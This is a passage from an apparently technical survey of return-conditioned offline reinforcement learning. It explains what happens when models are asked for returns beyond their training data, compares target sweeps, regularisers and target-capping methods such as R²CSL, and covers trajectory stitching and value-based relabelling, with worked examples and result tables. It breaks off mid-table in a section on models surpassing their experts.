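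Their main comparison changes both the network and the use of the data, so it tests the Decision Transformer as a whole more than it tests conditioning. With the transformer held fixed, training on all the D4RL data gave 75.4 and training on the top 10% gave 72.9, which Omori and colleagues read as a hint that the transformer learns something from low-quality trajectories. On the robot-arm tasks, training on all the data did worse, with 86% against 91% for the successful trajectories alone. Neither gap is large compared with the variation between runs. There is thus little evidence that the rest of the data will improve the result for a user who wants only one high score, unless good examples are scarce.

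Both methods also require choosing a setting. Chen and colleagues called percentile imitation unrealistic because finding the best fraction requires trying several policies in the environment, but Omori and colleagues obtained the results above with the fraction fixed in advance at 10%. A conditioned model needs a target, and Omori and colleagues observe that the right target is obvious when success counts as 1 but much less obvious when returns run into the thousands. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried several targets for each return-conditioned method and reported the best result.

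## Asking for a score that no training example reached

In the example of the thousand answers, the Bayes formula is undefined when the requested score is 10, but a trained model will still write an answer. The answer's quality depends on the model's design and on how scores behave beyond the range of the data, which the data cannot show.

### What the training loss leaves open

Each term of the training loss tests the model's prediction at a score that some training trajectory received, so the loss never tests predictions at unseen scores. Suppose the training scores go up to 8 and we ask for a 10. If the model stored its predictions for each score separately, we could change all its predictions at 10 without changing the loss. Neural networks use the same weights for every score, so their predictions at 10 are a side effect of fitting the scores up to 8.

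This side effect depends partly on how the score enters the network. Some models learn a separate vector for each score, as language models do for each token in their vocabulary. Training never fits the vector for a 10, so asking for a 10 feeds the network more or less random numbers. Chen and colleagues' Decision Transformer instead multiplies the return by a set of learned weights. A higher return moves the input further along the same line, and the network continues the trend it found among lower returns in one way or another.

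When returns run into the thousands, most exact values never appear in the training data, but this rarely causes trouble because a network that has fitted returns of 299 and 301 will usually do something reasonable at 300. Targets above the highest score in the data are harder because they have examples on only one side.

A score that no training example reached may be impossible for the behaviour policy or merely rare. If the policy produces a 10 once in 10,000 answers, a dataset of 1,000 answers will contain no 10s about 90% of the time. The same dataset could also come from a policy that never produces a 10.

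A score can also be common in the training data from one state but never reached from another. Ding, Che and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models*, give the example of a robot climbing stairs towards a goal. It starts with a target that the data support, but one bad move leaves it too few steps to reach the goal. The remaining target is still the return for reaching the goal, which no training trajectory has earned from that position.

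### Steps and scores beyond the data

Suppose the training answers show between 0 and 6 steps, and each answer's score is its number of steps plus 2, so the scores run from 2 to 8. A linear model fits these data perfectly by writing two fewer steps than the requested score. If we ask it for a 10, it writes 8 steps.

If the rule continues to hold, the answer scores 10. But quality might peak at 7 steps, with a score of 9, and each further step might make the answer more tedious and lower the score by a point. The same answer would then score 8. If quality peaks at 6 steps instead, the answer would score 6.

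| Score requested | Steps written | Score if the rule continues | Score if quality peaks at 7 steps | Score if quality peaks at 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

All three possibilities give every training answer the score it received, so no analysis of the data can tell them apart. More answers from the same writers would not help, because these writers never show more than 6 steps. The usual precaution of holding back the best examples as a test would not help either, because a linear model trained only on answers with up to 4 steps would correctly predict how to earn a 7 and an 8, and so pass the test, whichever column of the table is true.

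The straight line is also only one of many ways to fit the data. Let $g$ be the requested score, and consider a model that writes

$$(g-2) + c\,(g-2)(g-3)(g-4)(g-5)(g-6)(g-7)(g-8)$$

steps. The long product is zero for every score from 2 to 8, so the model fits the training data perfectly for any value of $c$. At $g = 10$ the product is 40,320. With $c = -0.0001$, the model would respond to a request for a 10 with about 4 steps, which earn a 6. Regularisation that penalises large coefficients would set $c$ to zero and leave the straight line. That is a sensible preference, but it comes from the person who chose the penalty and has no support in the scores themselves.

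As the target rises past the best score in the data, the achieved score can therefore keep rising, level off or collapse. The linear model's score keeps rising if the rule continues and falls if quality peaks at 6 steps. A model that writes 6 steps for every request of 8 or more fits the data equally well, but its score levels off at 8 in all three cases.

### When extrapolation is justified

We can expect asking for a higher score to produce one if the score depends on the output's features in the same way beyond the training data, and if outputs with the features needed for that score are feasible. Both conditions are assumptions that have to come from knowledge of the task.

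The relation between score and output is more likely to hold when the requested score is only slightly above those in the training data, and when better outputs differ from worse ones in degree rather than in kind. Ding and colleagues argue that in almost all reinforcement learning tasks, trajectories with low returns look very different from those with high returns. A robot's shuffle is a different movement from a run, so a network that exaggerated the differences between a bad shuffle and a good one would not necessarily produce a run.

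A requested score can be impossible to reach even if the relation is stable. An eighth step doesn't help with a problem that takes 7 steps to solve, and a robot's motors have a maximum force. Every task with bounded rewards also has a highest possible return. No model can exceed it, so when a user requests more, the best possible outcome is for the achieved score to level off near the maximum.

Finally, the model must have learned the relation and must extrapolate it correctly. A model that followed the polynomial with $c = -0.0001$ would score 6 even if the rule of one point per step always held.

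### Raising the target for simulated robots

Researchers usually study this question with a target sweep, in which they train a model once, request higher and higher returns, and record the return it achieves for each request. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran such sweeps on the Decision Transformer and on RvS, the feedforward network of Emmons and colleagues. They used Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, with the same three kinds of D4RL data as before: medium-quality data, an agent's training history, and a mixture of medium-quality and expert data.

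Return-conditioned models typically followed the target return until it approached the best return in the data. Beyond that point, RvS kept its performance on the medium-quality and mixed datasets, but its return dropped quickly on the training-history dataset, where most trajectories are poor. The Decision Transformer's return levelled off on all three. When Nguyen and colleagues trained RvS on the training history of a HalfCheetah agent and requested an expert's return, it scored −0.4 on the D4RL scale, below the 0 that a random policy scores.

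Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, report a smaller sweep over three robots. They asked RvS for returns of 70, 90 and 110 on the same scale, with five random seeds for each. Averaged over the robots, their results were:

| Source of the data | Asked for 70 | Asked for 90 | Asked for 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One medium-quality policy | 55.4 | 52.3 | 44.3 |
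| An agent's whole training up to medium quality | 36.3 | 36.8 | 22.0 |
| Medium-quality and expert policies | 71.8 | 85.5 | 101.3 |

When the data included expert trajectories, the achieved return rose with the request. Without them, requesting 110 gave the worst results of the three requests, and lowering the request to 70 raised the achieved return by 11 to 14 points on average. The higher request therefore hurt results for users without expert data, who have the most reason to ask for more than their data show.

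A pricing simulation by Rawat suggests that high targets can also cause trouble outside robotics. A retailer has 20 periods to sell 30 units of perishable stock, and demand is random. Rawat trained several methods on 500 recorded episodes and asked the return-conditioned ones for roughly the return that an optimal policy would earn on average. When the recorded prices were sensible, RvS achieved 97.0% of the optimum, the Decision Transformer 96.3% and plain imitation 96.8%. When 90% of the recorded behaviour was random, plain imitation still achieved at least 95%, but both return-conditioned methods dropped to 86%. Because demand is random, a few lucky episodes in either dataset may have reached the target, so the simulation tests a rarely reached score more than an unseen one.

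### Why one network levels off and another collapses

Nguyen and colleagues trained the Decision Transformer and RvS on the same trajectories, so the data cannot explain why the Decision Transformer levelled off and RvS collapsed. They suggest that the difference comes from how each network receives the target. The Decision Transformer takes returns and states as separate items in a sequence, and its attention layers can give the returns little weight and still predict actions well from the states. RvS receives the state and the target joined into one input, so an extreme target affects everything the network computes.

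They tested this explanation by changing the Decision Transformer so that it joined the return and state at each time step into a single item. The altered model followed the target return closely within the range of the data, but its performance fell quickly once the target went outside it. This is good evidence that the form of the input matters, although it doesn't show directly that the original model was ignoring the return.

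The Decision Transformer's layer normalisation may also contribute. Chen and colleagues apply it to each embedded return, which rescales the vector to a standard size. As the return grows, the rescaled vector approaches a fixed direction, so the rest of the network receives almost the same input for all very high returns. Once the return and state share one vector, a very large return would also shrink the state's contribution when the layer rescales them together. Nguyen and colleagues do not test this possibility.

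RvS has a further problem when it falls short of its target. Its input is the remaining target divided by the number of steps left, so a shortfall early in the episode makes later requests more extreme. Suppose we ask for 1,000 points in 100 steps, or 10 per step, and the agent earns only 5 per step. After 50 steps it still needs 750 points, and the request has risen to 15 per step. After 90 steps it needs 550, and the request is 55 per step. A target that starts slightly too high can therefore take the network far outside its training data by the end of the episode.

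Levelling off is safer than collapse, but it is not evidence that the model interpreted the request correctly. A network that gives extreme returns little weight may do the same with ordinary ones, in which case a user who wants an intermediate score would have less control over the result.

### How the error grows with distance

The robot experiments do not distinguish between the task changing beyond the data and the model failing to learn it. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a setting where the same rule is known to hold beyond the data. It studies diffusion models, which generate an output by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A small set of examples has noisy reward labels, and a much larger set has none. The method fits a reward predictor to the labelled examples, uses it to label the rest, and trains a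 diffusion model to generate examples given their predicted reward.

The analysis assumes that each example has $D$ measured coordinates but that real examples lie in a flat subspace with only $d$ dimensions. For images or proteins, the subspace represents realistic or physically stable outputs. Within it, examples follow a Gaussian distribution and reward is a linear function of position, so a higher reward always lies further along the same direction. Leaving the subspace reduces the reward. The relation between position and reward is stable by assumption, and even very high rewards have a small positive probability.

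If $a$ is the target reward, Theorem 4.6 bounds the shortfall by three terms:

$$a - \mathbb E[\text{reward achieved}] \;\le\; \mathcal E_1 + \mathcal E_2 + \mathcal E_3 .$$

$\mathcal E_1$ comes from errors in the reward predictor and $\mathcal E_3$ from outputs that leave the subspace. $\mathcal E_2$ measures how far the diffusion model misses the correct distribution within the subspace. When the covariance of the underlying Gaussian is known, $\mathcal E_2$ grows in proportion to

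$$a \cdot \max(a, d)\cdot n^{-1/6},$$

where $n$ is the number of unlabelled examples. Up to constants, the error grows linearly with the target while $a$ is below $d$, and with its square once $a$ is above $d$. Yuan and colleagues attribute the change to coverage, which is sufficient for near targets and very poor for distant ones.

If we ignore $\mathcal E_1$ and $\mathcal E_3$, and suppose $d = 16$ and $\mathcal E_2 = 0.01 \cdot a \cdot \max(a, 16)$, a target of 16 guarantees a reward of at least 13.4. A target of 50 guarantees at least 25, the highest guarantee for any target. A target of 100 guarantees nothing above 0, because the possible error is then as large as the target. More data would raise the best target, but slowly. Doubling a distant target quadruples $\mathcal E_2$, and because of the sixth root, cancelling that increase takes $4^6$, or 4,096, times as many unlabelled examples.

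These figures describe a worst case, and a real model may do much better. But Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with $d = 16$ and $D = 64$, where the average reward rose almost in line with the target for small targets, then began to fall as the target increased further. At those larger targets, the generated examples had moved away from the subspace, and their rewards were more spread out and mostly below the target. So a request for a distant target can fail even if the rule still holds there, because the model learned the rule from examples that were all some way from that target.

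They also tried targets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Their "true" reward was the output of an image-recognition network with a randomly initialised final layer, which turned out to be higher for colourful natural scenes. They trained a second network to predict this reward and used its predictions to steer each denoising step. Higher targets produced images with higher predicted rewards, but the gap between predicted and true reward widened. The images became more vivid and, at the highest targets, visibly worse. This experiment tests the same trade-off by steering an existing model instead of training one on labelled outputs.

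The problem remains even without a reward predictor. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) gives a later theory of the same task, in which the diffusion model learns directly from the measured rewards. Its bound on the shortfall still contains a target-dependent coefficient that measures how far the requested distribution is from the one that produced the data.

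### Training a model to level off

The ordinary loss has no terms for unseen targets, so one remedy is to add some, as Nguyen and colleagues do with what they call a conservative regulariser. They take the trajectories in the top 5% by return and raise each return label by a random amount, large enough that the new label at least matches the best return in the dataset. On the robot tasks, the new labels range from that best return to about 3,500 points above it. The regulariser then penalises the network if its action under the raised label differs from the action in the data.

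The network thus learns to respond to requests for scores beyond the data with actions like those in the best recorded trajectories. Restricting the inflated labels to those trajectories is important. When Nguyen and colleagues applied them to all trajectories, or to the better half, the network learned to produce mediocre actions for very high requests, so it performed poorly on the Walker2d training history.

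They combined the regulariser with a sampling scheme that favours high-return trajectories, and requested an expert's return on nine D4RL datasets. RvS's average score rose from 64.6 to 76.5, and the Decision Transformer's rose from 66.7 to 71.9 with the sampling scheme alone. Nearly two thirds of the gain for RvS came from two HalfCheetah datasets on which the original network had collapsed. On the medium-quality HalfCheetah data, RvS scored 16.2 with neither change, 4.0 with the sampling scheme alone and 40.7 with the regulariser alone. Training more often on high-return trajectories evidently did not teach the network how to respond to requests for returns higher than theirs.

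Conservative Q-learning still averaged 80.6 on these datasets. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not make the achieved return follow targets higher than any return in the training data, and they leave open whether any method could.

### Asking for the highest supported score

The alternative is to change the request instead of the model. The simplest way is to cap the target at the best return in the data. Nguyen and colleagues tested RvS with targets of 0.8 times that return, the return itself, an expert's return and twice an expert's return. The best return gave the highest score on two of the three Walker2d datasets, and 0.8 times the best return did on the medium-quality one.

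A single cap for the whole dataset has two weaknesses. The best return may come from one unusual trajectory, so the network has very little to learn from. It may also be out of reach from the agent's current state, as it was for the robot on the stairs. More recent methods therefore estimate a separate target for each state.

Ding and colleagues first change what the network predicts. They argue that an ordinary return-conditioned network tends to treat each return as an unrelated task. In their example, only three recorded actions led to the high return. The correct policy for that return would go up half the time, but by chance (a probability of one in eight) none of the three actions was "up". A network trained only on these three cases will learn that going up never leads to the high return.

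Their method instead learns two quantities, the behaviour policy $\beta(a \mid s)$ and the probability $P_\beta(g \mid s, a)$ of each return after each action, and multiplies them as in Bayes' rule. Because the probabilities of all returns after an action must sum to 1, every example affects the prediction for every return. If an action has led to a low return a hundred times, the method lowers the predicted probability that it leads to a high one, whereas an ordinary network may not.

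Bayes' rule still gives no meaningful answer for a return that both networks consider practically impossible, so the method also chooses the target. At each state it estimates the distribution of returns and finds the highest value $r$ that satisfies

$$P(\text{return} \ge r \mid s) \;\ge\; \delta .$$

It then conditions on a return of at least $r$. The number $\delta$ is the minimum coverage. In the example of the thousand answers, 2.8% scored an 8, so $\delta = 0.02$ would set the target to 8, and $\delta = 0.05$ would set it lower. When the robot on the stairs makes its bad move, the estimated distribution changes and the target falls. Ding and colleagues report improvements of up to 11% over ordinary return-conditioned methods on simulated robots and Atari games. The method changes both the model and the request, so we can't tell from that figure how much the choice of target contributed.

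### The algorithm and its guarantee

Liu and colleagues treat the choice of target as a separate problem and prove a guarantee for their method. Their algorithm, R²CSL, trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy and a separate function $f^\star(s, h)$, which gives the highest return-to-go that the behaviour policy can produce from state $s$ at step $h$. At each step, the agent uses the value of $f^\star$ for its current state as the target. Because it sets a new target each time instead of subtracting rewards from an initial one, an early mistake cannot leave it with an impossible target.

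Chen and colleagues used a similar idea in 2021 to illustrate the Decision Transformer. They trained a model on random walks through a small graph, with a penalty of 1 for every step before the goal. At each node, the model first generated a return, with a bias towards the highest possible returns, and then an action to match. It found the shortest paths, although the data contained only random walks.

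In a deterministic environment with few enough states to list, $f^\star$ is easy to compute as the highest return-to-go among the recorded trajectories that pass through the current state at the current step. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as any return-conditioned policy that starts with a supported target and subtracts each reward. The policy can also do better than the best recorded trajectory by switching to a more promising one along the way.

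Their guarantee for a trained policy closely resembles the one that Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved for ordinary conditioning. Let $\alpha^\star$ be the lowest probability, across states, that the behaviour policy earns the highest supported return. With $N$ trajectories of $H$ steps, the shortfall from the ideal version of the policy is at most of the order

$$\frac{C}{\alpha^\star}\,H^2\left(k\,N^{-1/4} + e\right),$$

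where $C$ has the same meaning as in that earlier bound, $k$ depends on the class of policies, and $e$ reflects how well that class can represent the right answer. The method thus removes unseen targets without making rare ones any easier to learn.

The dataset must also be large enough to contain the highest supported return at every state. Suppose there are 100 equally common states, 10 steps and an $\alpha^\star$ of 0.1. Each trajectory then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing the best return from a given state at a given step. By Liu and colleagues' argument, about 9,900 trajectories are enough to be 95% sure that the dataset contains the best return for every state and step.

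### How high to set the supported target

In larger or random environments, a network has to estimate $f^\star$, and the highest recorded return may be a fluke. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate a value near the top of the distribution of returns, and a setting $q$ between 0 and 1 controls how near. They compare quantile and expectile regression. At $q = 0.99$, quantile regression estimates the return that only 1% of trajectories from a state exceed. Expectile regression is similar but penalises squared errors, which makes it more sensitive to outliers.

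Expectile regression can also produce a target that no trajectory achieved. Suppose 90 trajectories from some state scored 2 points and 10 scored 8. At $q = 0.99$, quantile regression gives 8, but expectile regression gives 7.5. Liu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment without ties between the returns of different actions, quantile regression recovers the ideal policy exactly, given enough data and a $q$ above $1 - \alpha^\star/2$. They also construct a case in which expectile regression cannot recover it.

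The right $q$ therefore depends on how rare the good trajectories are. In a simulated maze where 10% of the trajectories reached the goal, both kinds of estimate succeeded with $q = 0.95$ and failed with 0.85. When only 1% reached it, $q = 0.99$ succeeded and 0.90 failed.

On the nine D4RL robot datasets, Liu and colleagues compared R²CSL with RvS at fixed targets of 70, 90 and 110. The total scores were:

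| Method | Setting | Total over nine datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RvS | Target of 70 | 490.6 |
| RvS | Target of 90 | 523.7 |
| RvS | Target of 110 | 502.7 |
| R²CSL, expectile | $q = 0.9$ | 521.1 |
| R²CSL, expectile | $q = 0.99$ | 587.6 |
| R²CSL, expectile | $q = 0.999$ | 586.0 |
| R²CSL, quantile | $q = 0.9$ | 558.8 |
| R²CSL, quantile | $q = 0.99$ | 601.9 |
| R²CSL, quantile | $q = 0.999$ | 623.3 |

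If we pick the best of the three fixed targets for each dataset after seeing the results, RvS totals 587.2. R²CSL with $q = 0.99$ matches or slightly exceeds this without that tuning. Most of its advantage over a fixed target thus seems to come from finding a suitable target for each dataset, which would otherwise require trials in the environment. The benefit was smaller for the Decision Transformer, whose total rose from 672.6 to about 688, as we would expect if it already performs fairly well when targets are too high.

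The most extreme setting can lower scores. With the expectile version, raising $q$ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced the score for Hopper, a one-legged robot, from 54.5 to 46.4 on medium-quality data and from 106.6 to 98.6 on mixed medium-quality and expert data. Liu and colleagues blame outliers among the estimated targets. They also write that the quantile version stops improving at 0.999, although its total score increased by 21 points. That increase came mainly from the Hopper and Walker2d training histories, where good trajectories are rare and a $q$ of 0.99 may still have been too low. The results show that the best setting varies between datasets, but they do not identify what it is, because each experiment used only five seeds and standard deviations reached 31 points on one dataset.

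### The case against capping the target

Capping the target also prevents extrapolation that would have worked. Nguyen and colleagues object to capping targets at the best recorded return for this reason, and prefer their regulariser because it discourages departures from the data without forbidding them. In the steps example, a cap turns every request above 8 into a request for an 8. If the rule continues, the cap lowers the score by 2 points on a request for a 10. If quality peaks at 7 steps, the cap lowers the score by 1 point on a request for a 9 and makes no difference on a request for a 10. The cap raises the score only if quality peaks at 6 steps, by 1 point on a request for a 9 and 2 points on a request for a 10.

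A cap on the target score is therefore most valuable when a bad output would have serious consequences and nobody can check it before use. If each output is easy to score, a developer can raise the target gradually and stop when the scores fall. The offline setting rules out such trials, so most of the methods above were designed to work without them.

Nguyen and colleagues cite two Atari games, Qbert and Seaquest, as evidence that extrapolation can work. They requested five times the best return in the data, and report that their regularised network earned much more than that best return in both games. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, it scored 19.1 in Qbert and 1.4 in Seaquest.

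The comparison with plain imitation weakens this evidence. Chen and colleagues' imitation model, which receives no target, scored 17.3 in Qbert and 2.1 in Seaquest on the same scale and with similarly sampled data. If a score of 1.4 in Seaquest is well above the best recorded game, then so is 2.1. Either the recorded maximum understates how well the recorded players could do, or something other than the high target accounts for the gain.

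## Exceeding the data by recombining its parts

A model can outperform every trajectory in its training data using only behaviour found in that data, provided that different trajectories did well at different stages. It does this by combining parts of different trajectories into a better one, which reinforcement learning researchers call stitching. The combined trajectory's return is not in the data, but each of its steps is, so the model only has to identify which parts fit together and doesn't have to extrapolate to better behaviour outside the data.

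### Two halves with a shared middle state

Suppose a dataset contains two trajectories, A and B, that start in the same state and pass through the same middle state. For simplicity, each half is a single action.

| Trajectory | First half | Second half | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| First half of A, second half of B (not in the data) | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Dynamic programming finds the combination by working backwards from the end. The best recorded action from the middle state earns 5, so the middle state is worth 5. A's first action is therefore worth 5 + 5 = 10, and B's is worth 1 + 5 = 6. In a deterministic environment the general rule is

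$$Q^*(s,a) = r + \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $Q^*$ is the total still to come if the best actions follow. The maximum covers every recorded action from $s'$, whichever trajectory it belongs to, and this is how the method stitches. Q-learning applies the rule over and over to single recorded steps. It is one form of temporal-difference learning, in which the estimate for each state depends on the estimate for the next.

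A return-conditioned model trains on labels for whole trajectories, so both first actions carry the label 6. If we ask for 6, the model picks each action half the time. A's first action earns 5, which leaves a target of 1, and at the middle state only A's poor second half matches that. B's first action leaves a target of 5, which only the good second half matches. The model finishes with exactly 6 either way. If we ask for 10, no first action in the data carries that label, so the first choice depends on how the network extrapolates.

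Liu and colleagues set a new target at each state, which solves half of the problem. Their method would set a target of 6 at the start and 5 at the middle, so it would earn 10 when it happened to begin with A and 6 when it began with B.

Whether more data would help depends on who produced the trajectories. If one player had chosen each half at random, a quarter of a large dataset would earn 10, and a request for 10 would work. With ten such stages instead of two, fewer than one trajectory in a thousand would go well at every stage, so the data would have low coverage of the top score. But if A and B came from two players with fixed habits, no trajectory would earn 10, however large the dataset. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, point out that researchers use "stitching" for both cases, although more data would solve only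 the first.

### Three states and unlimited data

Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a small example of the case with fixed habits. It has three states, episodes of at most two steps, and no randomness in the environment. Two processes supply the data:

- The first process starts at $s_0$ and chooses between two actions at random. Action $a_1$ leads to $s_2$, where this process always takes the bad action $a_0$. All its episodes earn 0.
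- The second process starts at $s_1$, reaches $s_2$, and always takes the good action $a_1$ there. All its episodes earn 1.

We then place the agent at $s_0$. The best plan is to take $a_1$ twice, which earns 1. The data show that the first $a_1$ leads to $s_2$ and the second earns a point there, so dynamic programming finds the plan.

If we condition the policy on a return of 1 at $s_0$, the Bayes formula is undefined, because every episode from $s_0$ earned 0. If we condition it on 0, the policy is well defined and takes $a_1$ half the time. When it reaches $s_2$, it has received no reward, so the target is still 0. The only action at $s_2$ with a return of 0 is the bad one, so the agent never earns anything. These probabilities are exact, so more data would not change the result.

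The agent can succeed if someone raises the target from 0 to 1 when it reaches $s_2$, but only half the time, because a target of 0 at $s_0$ does not favor $a_1$. A Decision Transformer, which reads the whole history, would do worse. In the data, the history "$s_0$, then $a_1$, then $s_2$" is always followed by the bad action, so raising the target at $s_2$ creates a combination of history and target that the data never contains.

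The same difficulty applies to text. A language model's state is the whole text so far, so two answers that begin differently never reach the same state. The model can recombine their parts only to the extent that its network treats similar texts alike.

Neural networks do generalise in this way, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested the methods on a simulated point that had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Some recorded trajectories went upwards from the starting area, and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS did almost as well as the value-based methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When the researchers added trajectories that went right from the starting area, RvS failed too, and TD3+BC, one of the value-based methods, struggled. RvS had succeeded earlier because, given a return that was not in the data, it defaulted to the usual behaviour, which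 happened to lead to a place from which recorded trajectories reached the goal.

### Familiar states and goals in new pairs

Ghugare and colleagues treat stitching as combinatorial generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar things. They mostly study models conditioned on a goal state. In their basic example, one policy travels from state 2 through state 3 to state 5, and another travels from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. Each training example pairs a state with a goal that the same trajectory reached later, so state 2 is never paired with goal 4, even in unlimited data. Yet a policy that simply imitated the pooled data would sometimes travel from 2 to 4, because at state 3 it would follow each of the original policies half the time.

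The pooled policy visits each state as often as the two original policies do on average, but it differs from them in where an agent goes next, given where it has been. Ordinary guarantees for supervised learning assume that test cases come from the same distribution as training cases, so they do not cover the pair (2, 4).

This analysis offers a second explanation for the strong maze results of Emmons and colleagues. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the test pairs in the D4RL mazes already occurred together in the training data, so an agent could do well without stitching. They collected new data in which each policy stayed in its own region of the maze, with only a small overlap between regions, and tested agents on journeys from one region to another. RvS and the Decision Transformer both struggled. Ten times as much data barely helped the Decision Transformer, and extra layers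 made no difference.

Some runs did succeed, perhaps because a model can pass a stitching test through a lucky shortcut. In a smaller experiment with a five-state environment, 3 of 10 Decision Transformers made a journey that required stitching. Those three had learned to go up from the starting state whatever the goal, which happened to be correct. The other seven had learned to go right whenever state 4 was the goal, whatever the current state. After the researchers changed the data so that the correct action from the starting state depended on the goal, all ten models failed. In a second environment, the same change reduced the number of successful models from ten to zero.

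Their remedy is to create the missing pairs by data augmentation:

1. Take a training example with state $s$, action $a$ and goal $g$.
2. Find a state $w$ close to $g$, usually from another trajectory.
3. Pick a state that came after $w$ in that trajectory, and use it as the new goal for action $a$ in state $s$.

A clustering algorithm groups nearby states in advance. The method replaces half of the goals in this way and otherwise trains as before. It improved RvS on five of six maze tasks and on all four tasks where the agent received images. In one of the image tasks, which used a return instead of a goal, the agent had to collect two keys worth 1 point each. Each data-collecting policy had collected only one key, and the researchers asked for the unseen return of 2.

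Unlike ordinary supervised learning, the augmentation assumes that an agent that can reach $g$ can also continue from $w$. This assumption fails when a thin wall separates $g$ from $w$. Ghugare and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee only for cases where nearby states are about equally easy to reach, and they name the need for a suitable distance measure as the main limitation.

### Relabelling returns with learned values

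Another remedy keeps return conditioning and corrects the labels. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, first run conservative Q-learning on the data to estimate $\hat V(s)$, the return obtainable from each state. They then go through each trajectory from the end to the beginning and compute new labels:

$$\hat R_t \;\leftarrow\; r_t + \max\big(\hat R_{t+1},\ \hat V(s_{t+1})\big).$$

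The label for an action is now its reward plus the larger of the return that followed in this trajectory and the estimated value of the next state. In the two-halves example, A's return after the middle state was only 1, but that state's estimated value is 5, so the label for A's first action rises from 6 to 10. The label for its poor second action stays at 1. A request for 10 now selects A's first action, and the remaining target of 5 selects B's second. Because 10 is now a label in the training data, the request no longer depends on extrapolation.

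In the three-state example, the same rule raises the label for taking $a_1$ at $s_0$ from 0 to 1. That is enough for a network that reads only the current state. A transformer that reads the whole history would still have no example of the good action following that history, so it would also have to generalise between histories.

Yamagata and colleagues tested the method in mazes where the agent received a reward only at the goal. The scores below are averages over five random seeds, on the D4RL scale:

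| Maze | Conservative Q-learning | Decision Transformer | With relabelling | With discounted relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

Relabelling helped in every maze but at first left a large gap to Q-learning. The value estimates discounted each reward by 1% per step of delay, but the recorded returns did not. A reward 100 steps away therefore counted for only 37% of its size in the estimate, which was often too low to replace the recorded return. Discounting the returns as well removed most of the gap. However, the researchers used a different discount for the large maze, and they tuned such settings with access to the environment, which a truly offline method would not have.

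They also tested directly whether each method could exceed its data. They took the training history of a Hopper robot, removed a growing share of the best trajectories, and compared each method with the best remaining trajectory. Conservative Q-learning beat that trajectory whenever they had removed any. The Decision Transformer never beat it, but the relabelled version did when they removed the largest shares.

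Relabelling also passes on errors in the value estimates. Because the rule takes the larger of two numbers, it ignores estimates that are too low and uses those that are too high. Conservative Q-learning reduces this risk by aiming for a lower bound on the true value, but it still overestimated many states in the Walker2d training history when Yamagata and colleagues moved all reward to the end of the episode. The Decision Transformer scored 51.6 on that dataset with the original labels and 29.6 with the new ones. Making the value estimates more conservative raised the score with new labels only to 46.9.

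*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* describes several methods from 2024 that use estimated values to train the policy directly, adjusting it towards higher-value actions. The paper's own method keeps the recorded returns and adds a penalty whenever requesting a higher return leads to an action with a lower estimated value. It trains the value estimate at the same time, using the actions the policy would take if asked for a higher return than the recorded one. In the limit of very high requested returns, the policy provably chooses the action with the highest estimated value, if the data cover every possible action.

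All these methods get both their ability to stitch and their weaknesses from the value estimate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that guarantees for dynamic programming do not require whole successful trajectories, but do require a family of functions that can represent the result of every backward update. It is harder to judge whether this condition holds than whether a network can imitate the data. Current deep-learning versions of dynamic programming are also often unstable in practice.

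### Stitching without temporal-difference learning

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, question whether stitching needs backward updates. In realistic tasks, two trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state, so even temporal-difference methods rely on a network that treats similar states alike. They compare temporal-difference methods with Monte Carlo methods, which estimate values only from observed outcomes, in a grid where an agent carries boxes to target positions.

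In one test, agents trained on moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a temporal-difference method was nearly perfect, and both Monte Carlo methods did far worse than in training. With four boxes, the temporal-difference method's success rate also fell to 0%. It often failed after moving one box towards the final quarter too early, which produced an arrangement that had never occurred in training.

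In another test, one of three boxes was already in place during training, and the agents later had to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods did nearly as well as in training. Larger networks narrowed the remaining gap for both kinds of method, and network size mattered more than which kind was used.

These results show that a network can sometimes recombine experience without backward updates, but they are weak evidence that return-conditioned models will do so. The agents gathered 500 million steps of fresh data and chose actions by estimated value. Ghugare and colleagues instead trained imitation models on fixed data and found that extra layers did not help. The Monte Carlo methods also failed in the first test, which more closely resembles the case of two trajectories that share a middle state.

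### Averaging out individual errors

A model can also exceed its sources without joining trajectories, if many people produced the data and their mistakes differ. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines transcendence as a model earning a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its data.

Suppose one chess player always plays the best move in openings but picks at random among ten moves in endgames, and a second player does the reverse. A model trained on equal numbers of their moves, without labels showing who made each one, learns the average of their habits. In every position it gives the best move a probability of 0.55 and each of the other nine 0.05.

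How well the model plays depends on the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely options. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ usually means raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ (squaring it when $\tau = 0.5$) and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

| Player | Best move in openings | Best move in endgames | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 100% | 10% | 55% |
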